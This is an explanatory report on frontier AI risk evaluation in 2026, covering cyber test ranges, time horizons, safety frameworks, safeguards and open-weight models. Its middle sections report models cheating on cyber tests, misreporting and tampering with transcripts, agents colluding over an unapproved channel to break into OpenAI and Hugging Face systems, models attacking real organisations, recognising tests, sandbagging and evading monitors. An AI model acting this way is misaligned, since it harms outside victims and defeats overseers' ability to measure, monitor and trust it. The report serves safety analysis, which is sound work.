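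On its first use, the range usefully separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors. If OpenAI had been able to run it when it released Sol in July, it could have accurately reported that its best model had failed the hardest test available. That reassurance about its best model would have lasted about two months, until GPT-6 Astra came out in early September. The test took more than twice that long to build.

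AISI also tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI first estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months because of newer models, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

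A range can be out of date when it opens, because a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by a factor of 2^(5/4.7), or about 2.1, during five months of construction. For the range to remain too hard for the best models for a year after it opens, its tasks would have to be about 12 times as long as those the best models can complete when construction begins. Under the older estimate of a doubling every eight months, tasks about four times as long would have been enough.

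The trend is an imperfect forecast because AISI measured it on a narrow set of cyber tasks, and the apparent speed of progress depends on the token limit. Tasks that take people longer are also not always harder for models. Still, the measured rate would have to be very wrong for today's hardest range to remain a barrier for long.

A range can become more useful for some purposes after a model has solved it. When every model fails, the cause may be the models, the token limit or a fault in the range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra now serve as positive controls for Zero Energy, because they show that a capable model can solve it with a known budget. Repeated failure by another model under the same conditions is therefore reasonable evidence that it is weaker than the Astra models at this kind of attack. However, the two controls are closely related, and a model with different strengths might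 fail Zero Energy and still be dangerous elsewhere.

### From a solved range to major damage

The test ended when a model obtained the administrator's credential. In principle, an intruder could have used the credential to read and change confidential research, but AISI did not test whether the models could steal data or damage systems. Even the theft of all of one research company's data would usually cause far less than the $1 billion in losses from a single incident that California's law treats as catastrophic.

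An attacker would first need a way into the network to cause damage on that scale, and in Zero Energy the configuration error partly supplied one. The attacker would then have to avoid the security staff or finish before they responded. If a company leaves its alerts unread from Friday evening to Monday morning, an intruder has about 60 hours, which is longer than any of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took. But a team that finds and isolates intruders within two hours would have stopped even the fastest run.

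Nobody has shown in these ranges that a model can hide from such a team. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at taking over a network, but on Irregular's short tasks in avoiding detection it scored 52 percent and Sol scored 51 percent. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets, although it judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. These two findings are some of the most reassuring available for the model, but they come from one company's tests and could change with the next release.

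Haigh likewise does not see the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Help Net Security reports that he considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. He also expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, and an attacker could run them without a provider's safeguards.

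Low cost could make up for a low success rate. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to $168,000. If the attacker had a foothold in a thousand companies and only 1 percent of the attacks succeeded, ten companies would still lose control of important systems. Ten unrelated intrusions might do serious harm without amounting to one major incident, but the danger would be much greater if one of the ten companies supplied software or services that thousands of others depend on.

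Attacks on physical infrastructure face further obstacles. An intruder who controls the computers at a power station or waterworks still has to understand the equipment well enough to cause lasting harm, and operators may be able to take manual control or shut the plant down safely. Cooling Tower tests part of this problem, and a model solved it in May, but it is only one simulation and has no active defenders. The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The forecast covers only whether such an attack will happen, and ransomware can disrupt an operator's offices for weeks without damaging the plant.

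## When models cheat, recognise tests or leave the test environment

A score measures ability only if the model did the task the testers set. The score is too high if the model looked up the answer, and too low if it had too few tokens, had poor tools or held back. By mid-2026, cheating had made high scores as hard to trust as low ones. In several tests, models trying to finish a task also broke into the computers of real organisations.

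### Cheating in cyber tests

AISI counts an action as cheating, regardless of intent, if it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. In July 2026, AISI looked for cheating in cyber tasks where a model has to find a hidden flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to.

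The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent). The rates for the other four models were 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. If each model had about 475 runs, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks training methods explain much of the variation.

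AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to flag cheating in the transcripts may have missed some cases. The rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have gained the model nothing. Before AISI publishes a capability result, its staff read the transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated the score. As far as AISI knows, none of its published results include a successful cheat, though its staff may have missed some.

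Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more useful. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 percent of its cheating actions, and in 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

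Cheating is especially hard to score in a cyber test because some shortcuts are themselves hacking. Finding a published solution on the internet shows little skill, but breaking into the machine running the test shows the kind of skill the test should measure, even though nobody intended that machine as a target. If testers record the break-in as a failure, they understate what an attacker could do with the model. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI believes it could have worked against less secure systems.

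### One model, three measurements

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can matter. METR gave the model more than 100 software tasks to estimate its time horizon at a 50 percent success rate. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and therefore published three estimates (METR, 2026).

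| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the first estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, and that the last amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. An increase that large would take about 21 months if time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for cyber tasks.

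None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody tested. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative about a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

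METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR's own test had failed to give a usable answer, so METR based it on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

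METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported the incidents, so METR expected OpenAI to notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A fall in incidents is therefore ambiguous unless testers can show that they would still catch misbehaviour.

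### Models that recognise a test

A model is test-aware if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Test awareness matters most in tests of conduct, which check whether a model chooses to break rules or deceive people, because a model may behave better when it recognises the test.

Researchers can look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning or its internal activity. The forum review *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, in behavioural audits, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned 10 to 15 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. Training can raise the rate, and Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an increase from 2 to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run.

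Later measurements suggest that models' written remarks reveal only a small part of how often they recognise tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Recognition had risen from 72 percent in the previous model, while disclosure had fallen from 11 percent. According to an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested.

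Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10 percent of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, testers will see a violation in only 2 percent of runs, and they will have a 13 percent chance of seeing none in 100 runs. If the model never recognised tests, that chance would be less than 1 in 30,000. More runs would help only with the tests that the model fails to recognise.

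Real models are unlikely to behave so consistently, but an Anthropic experiment suggests that awareness of being tested affects conduct. When researchers weakened an internal signal associated with recognising tests in Opus 4.6, the model misbehaved moderately more often. Apollo had found no severe misbehaviour in its early testing of the same model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's conduct without substantial further experiments, according to passages quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

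In a capability test, a model that recognises the test might deliberately perform below its ability, which would make a capable model look safe.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on the exploit-writing test ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that no human had directed the break-ins.

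METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

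The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to cheat. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents soon found a way to obtain the flags without doing the work, but they believed OpenAI's automatic scorer would reject these flags. The most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

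Some agents also interfered with the record of their own work. More than 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained deliberately false outputs. The false outputs they noticed were easy to spot and seemed to be trials of the method, and the investigators found no successful alteration of the main transcripts. But testers who rely on reading transcripts to catch cheating will have to protect them from the models they are testing.

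OpenAI could have acted sooner. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI's security monitoring detected the July activity on the 19th, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

### Other tests that reached real systems

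OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, affecting three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the worst case, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In another case, Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

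Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer would need around 70,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. But when Anthropic later recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. The behaviour had looked rare largely because the circumstances that led to it seldom arose. Anthropic had never tested the model on a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and its audits before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious.

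Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, mainly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Two newer models took harmful actions in about 30 percent of the simulated runs, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the experiment cannot show how they would act if they mistook a real network for a simulation.

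The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that the model, an early version of Opus 4.6, tried eight times to quit after its task became impossible, but another configuration error prevented it. The model then broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further case of similar severity.

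In AISI's incident, the models had permission to use the internet, so they did not escape the test environment. *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a model tried to deceive volunteers into accepting harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. Errors in some of the instructions had led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it acted this way in other runs even with correct instructions. The incident led AISI to restrict internet access in later tests.

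*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from tests on the day AISI's findings came out in August. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, however, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

### Harm that nobody requested

Testing can itself harm outsiders if the test environment's isolation fails, because testers often switch off safeguards and use models whose abilities are not yet known. Better precautions would reduce this risk considerably. OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. But such monitoring can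 fail, as when one of Anthropic's new monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

The incidents also expose a gap in misuse tests, which usually assume that someone who wants to cause harm asks a model for help. Here, nobody chose the real victims or asked for an attack on them. Tests of whether a novice can get dangerous instructions from a model would not have revealed this risk.

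Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because most of these models had been told to hack something and attacked the wrong target, with their usual safeguards off. A test in late October weakens that argument. Trajectory Labs asked 80 agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon to answer ten mathematics problems that did not exist. The agents could consult the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, and they repeatedly tried to get into it by unauthorised means, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. The testers switched them to a copy of the site, but the agents got back to the real one.

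The known damage from all these incidents is far below California's $1 billion threshold. But the state's law covers attacks by unsupervised models, so a developer cannot dismiss the risk just because no user asked for an attack. Developers therefore need tests that give models impossible tasks and expose them to realistic systems outside the permitted scope. Anthropic has added such tests to its pre-release checks and expects that other gaps remain.

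## Developers' risk decisions and their reliance on safeguards

Developers have to rely on imperfect tests when deciding whether to release a model. Large developers make this decision under published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds. If staff judge that a model has reached a threshold, or might have, the company is supposed to release it only with safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The company therefore has to judge both the model's capabilities and its safeguards.

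*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes how a developer could make both judgements checkable. The developer would state the maximum risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity. It would also pair each measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for the safeguards, and explain why meeting that standard keeps the remaining risk below the maximum. All twelve companies in the study scored below 25 percent on defining this maximum, and their overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. The study graded written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

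### The thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. The table paraphrases the definition of Critical cyber capability in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and the definitions of CB-1 and CB-2 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The other definitions follow the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework.

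| Threshold | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology | Meaningfully help a novice create a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove a bottleneck to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets |
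| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a broad goal |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |

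Words such as "meaningfully", "many" and "functionally" leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical partly because the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system during expert-led tests, and built working attacks from them. It also found and used two unknown flaws in a separate test. People could reasonably disagree about whether this amounts to "many" critical systems, especially as Irregular found that the model's attacks failed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a less cautious company could have used the same definition and results to justify a lower rating.

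### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

Until 2025, developers mostly relied on inability arguments. Anthropic departed from this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed a threshold similar to today's CB-1, though it had not established that it did. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cyber, again as a precaution.

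These decisions changed how companies respond when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous. Under an inability argument, a company can run more tests and wait for proof of danger, whereas a precautionary rule has it add safeguards while it is still unsure. But "cannot rule out" has no fixed probability attached, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company adds safeguards at a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous or only at 30 percent.

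In July 2026, OpenAI still used an inability argument for Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.6 Sol High but not Critical because, in testing, the model could find flaws and parts of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Twenty-nine days later, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, after delaying parts of its development to strengthen the safeguards. The inability argument may well have been correct for Sol, but it did not carry over to the next model.

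Developers have continued to make inability arguments about the next threshold up, as decisions since July show.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Thresholds the company treated as reached | Thresholds it judged the model had not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High in cyber and biology | Critical in both |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | CB-1 | CB-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical in cyber, High in biology | Critical in biology |
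| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | CB-1 | CB-2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Critical in cyber, High in biology | Critical in biology |

In biology, both companies now accept that their models may help novices with known weapons, and they rely on safeguards to prevent this. They still rely on tests to support their claim that the models cannot help experts create new weapons. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI has begun to prepare for when that claim no longer holds and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

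Outside testers disagreed about how close GPT-6.2 Astra had come to the Critical threshold. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and two leading experts considered the model weak at thinking up threats. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back, though the tests may simply measure different skills. Either way, the disagreement is a reason to be less confident that the model falls short of Critical.

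### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Both judgements can be true, because CB-2 concerns only whether the model would enable a group without rare experts to design a new weapon. A state laboratory that already employs such experts might work much faster with the model even if that threshold has not been crossed. This could still matter a great deal, because a weapons programme that takes one year instead of three leaves others less time to discover it.

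The evidence for such judgements comes largely from exercises in which specialists use a model on difficult planning tasks. In the Mythos exercise mentioned earlier, reviewers found flaws in even the best plans. Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2 shows more about how the company reasons about CB-2, although it tested a later model. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, specialists worked on one scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another about rare-earth elements. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5.

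The quality of the plans was much less impressive. No plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its small variations on existing work were. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

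To conclude that Mythos 5.2 remained below CB-2, Anthropic had to decide that a feasibility score of 3 was too low, and thezvi complains that it has not made clear what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic also had to assume that performance on bacteriophages and rare-earth elements predicts performance on weapons, and that a short exercise is enough to judge a project lasting months. The teams had operational problems with the software and tools that were not necessarily the model's fault, so a better-equipped team might have produced better plans.

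Expert judgement filled these gaps. It may be the best method available, since nobody has data for converting a feasibility score into a probability of mass casualties. The low scores are reasonable evidence that the model does not replace rare experts, but weaker evidence that it would not help teams that already have them, because those experts could reject its bad ideas and still save time. Anthropic held its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". On Mythos 5.2, thezvi agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden improvement in advance.

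Decisions are also hard to compare over time because the threshold can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy since the previous report.

### How companies justify their conclusions

Critics had complained since 2025 that most company reports listed test results and declared the models safe enough without connecting the two. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three biology tests and was close to saturating a fourth. It described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain which results would have led to a High rating. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not consistently get a person through the key stages of making a weapon. It supported this with scores from six multiple-choice tests,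 but gave no human scores for comparison.

Anthropic's reports had similar gaps. The company judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its thresholds of concern but mostly did not explain what the thresholds on individual tests meant. In its Claude Sonnet 3.7 report, it had said that its LAB-Bench evaluation was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that its next generation of models was below the LAB-Bench threshold but did not repeat that warning.

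Critics also thought the companies were not bringing out their models' full ability. On one set of AI research tasks, a Claude model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test but had scored 0.51 in METR's, though Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on another research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one.

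OpenAI explained its decision not to rate o3 High poorly, but the decision may have been right. The Active Site trial later found no significant benefit to novices from o3 and similar models, which is consistent with the decision. But OpenAI did not have that evidence at the time, and its published test scores gave readers more reason to doubt its conclusion than to accept it.

Company reports have since improved. OpenAI publishes a threshold for each of its main biology tests, and it explained which findings led it to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical in cyber. The final rating still depends on judgement. GPT-6 Astra's raw scores passed only two of the four thresholds for helping novices, but OpenAI rated it High in biology.

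Outsiders also examine more releases. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio chose its own methods and delivered its final report four days before the launch. These organisations can find and publish faults, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Companies also document little internal oversight. Of the twelve companies in the framework study, only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in detail, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

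### What safeguards have to achieve

A company that accepts that its model may be dangerous has to argue that it will block or catch misuse. OpenAI says it aims to "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. It relies on the model's refusals, automatic classifiers that screen conversations, and later detection of suspicious accounts. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic's classifiers send risky questions to a weaker model, which answers instead.

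OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59 percent chance of at least one success. A classifier that independently blocked 90 percent of the prompts that got past the model would reduce this to about 8 percent. The classifier would make no difference if the prompts that got past the model also got past the classifier.

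The comparison with Sol probably overstates Astra's advantage. The Astra system card explains that OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models' lower refusal rates were expected. To check whether Astra's training worked against unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model not used in that training. In a harder test, attackers could adapt over several turns, and Astra succeeded only if it gave no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra also did better than its predecessors on this test, which reflects the threat from a persistent attacker more closely than an average refusal rate does.

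Single-request tests also miss an advantage of safeguards, which is that serious harm takes many steps and the provider may need to catch only one of them. If an attacker has to make 20 dangerous requests and monitoring has an independent 10 percent chance of detecting each one, the attacker has an 88 percent chance of being caught. But if one method of disguise works for every request, the attacker may never be caught. A general bypass, one that works across many harmful requests, is therefore much more worrying than an occasional bad answer.

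SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra that shows why safeguard layers need separate tests. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of requests to get DNA orders past suppliers' screening, although previous pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and continued to help, but the method it gave might also have worked for the dangerous sequence. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

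Every version with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the fault. The fault would have mattered if someone had bypassed the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for an approved user. The perfect score after the repair is less informative than it seems, because OpenAI already knew which behaviour SecureBio had found and would test again.

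### The time needed to find a bypass

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 measures the strength of safeguards more directly, by how long expert testers need to find a general bypass. That time rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, but AISI still found a general bypass in every system it tested. A 40-fold increase would turn ten minutes into almost seven hours, which could deter a casual user but is a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend months on an attack.

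The time AISI's testers take to find a bypass could understate or overstate how well safeguards protect against misuse. The testers are unusually skilled, so a novice would probably need longer. They can also have access that no attacker has. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without certain guardrails, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off individual protections so that they could examine the others. But only one capable person has to find a bypass if that person then shares it. How quickly the provider discovers and closes published bypasses may therefore matter as much as how long it takes to find the first one.

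Developers have searched more intensively since then. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of processor time looking for general bypasses of GPT-5.6. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Neither result can be compared with AISI's figure. The length of OpenAI's search does not show how much an attacker would need to spend, and Anthropic's finding does not rule out less severe bypasses.

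Newer models also do not always resist jailbreaks better. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol resisted them less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and that OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusals before release. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at attacking. In a test of recent browser flaws, it ran its own code on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more capable, a safeguard that fails as often as before allows more harm.

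### Blocking less without protecting less

Strict safeguards also stop legitimate users, so companies face pressure to loosen them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards equally robust.

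This claim is plausible, because almost all blocked requests are probably harmless. Suppose that ten of a million sessions are malicious and that the classifiers block 50,000. If Anthropic removed 85 percent of those blocks, the number remaining would be nearly the same whether the classifiers still stopped all ten malicious sessions or let them all through. To show that protection had not weakened, the company would have to run the same set of known attacks before and after the change and publish how many got through each time.

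OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6.2, tightening the default limits on risky cyber requests and accepting that both models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Such limits lead security professionals to seek vetted access, where safety depends more on choosing the right customers.

### Approved users and unsupervised models

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and that organisations doing beneficial work in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers in November and plans to extend it to everyone approved for its most permissive security programme. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop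 working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown.

The same ability lets defenders repair flaws before attackers find them, and OpenAI has disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the software's maintainers. The public models' refusal rates show little about this risk. More relevant evidence would be how often the company approves a dishonest applicant, how quickly it notices a stolen account, and how much damage a user could do before then.

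Safeguards aimed at malicious users also do not cover a model that acts without permission, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. In a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the Astra system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

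The monitoring has become harder to trust. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evasion in some tests. These results do not show that the models evade monitors in ordinary use, but a developer that promises to catch dangerous behaviour has to show that its monitors work against a model trying to avoid them.

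## Comparing open-weight and closed models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) says that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. Companies that host open-weight models can still monitor their own customers, but an attacker with suitable hardware can run the model without a host.

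The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts well. Some models hardly refuse to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

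A model with a lower capability score can pose a higher risk. Suppose 100 attackers each want help with a dangerous task. A closed model that could do the task 80 percent of the time, with safeguards that stop 95 of the attackers, helps four of them. An open-weight model that succeeds only 30 percent of the time, with no working safeguards, helps 30. If someone shares a general bypass for the closed model's safeguards, that model helps 80 until the provider blocks it.

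Testers of an open-weight model also have to test more than the version the developer publishes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that testers should try a reasonable range of the changes an attacker could feasibly make, including further training.

### How far open models trail in cyber tests

AISI measures how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding the older closed model it matches, then counting the months between the two releases. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from 2026, trailed by 4 to 7 months.

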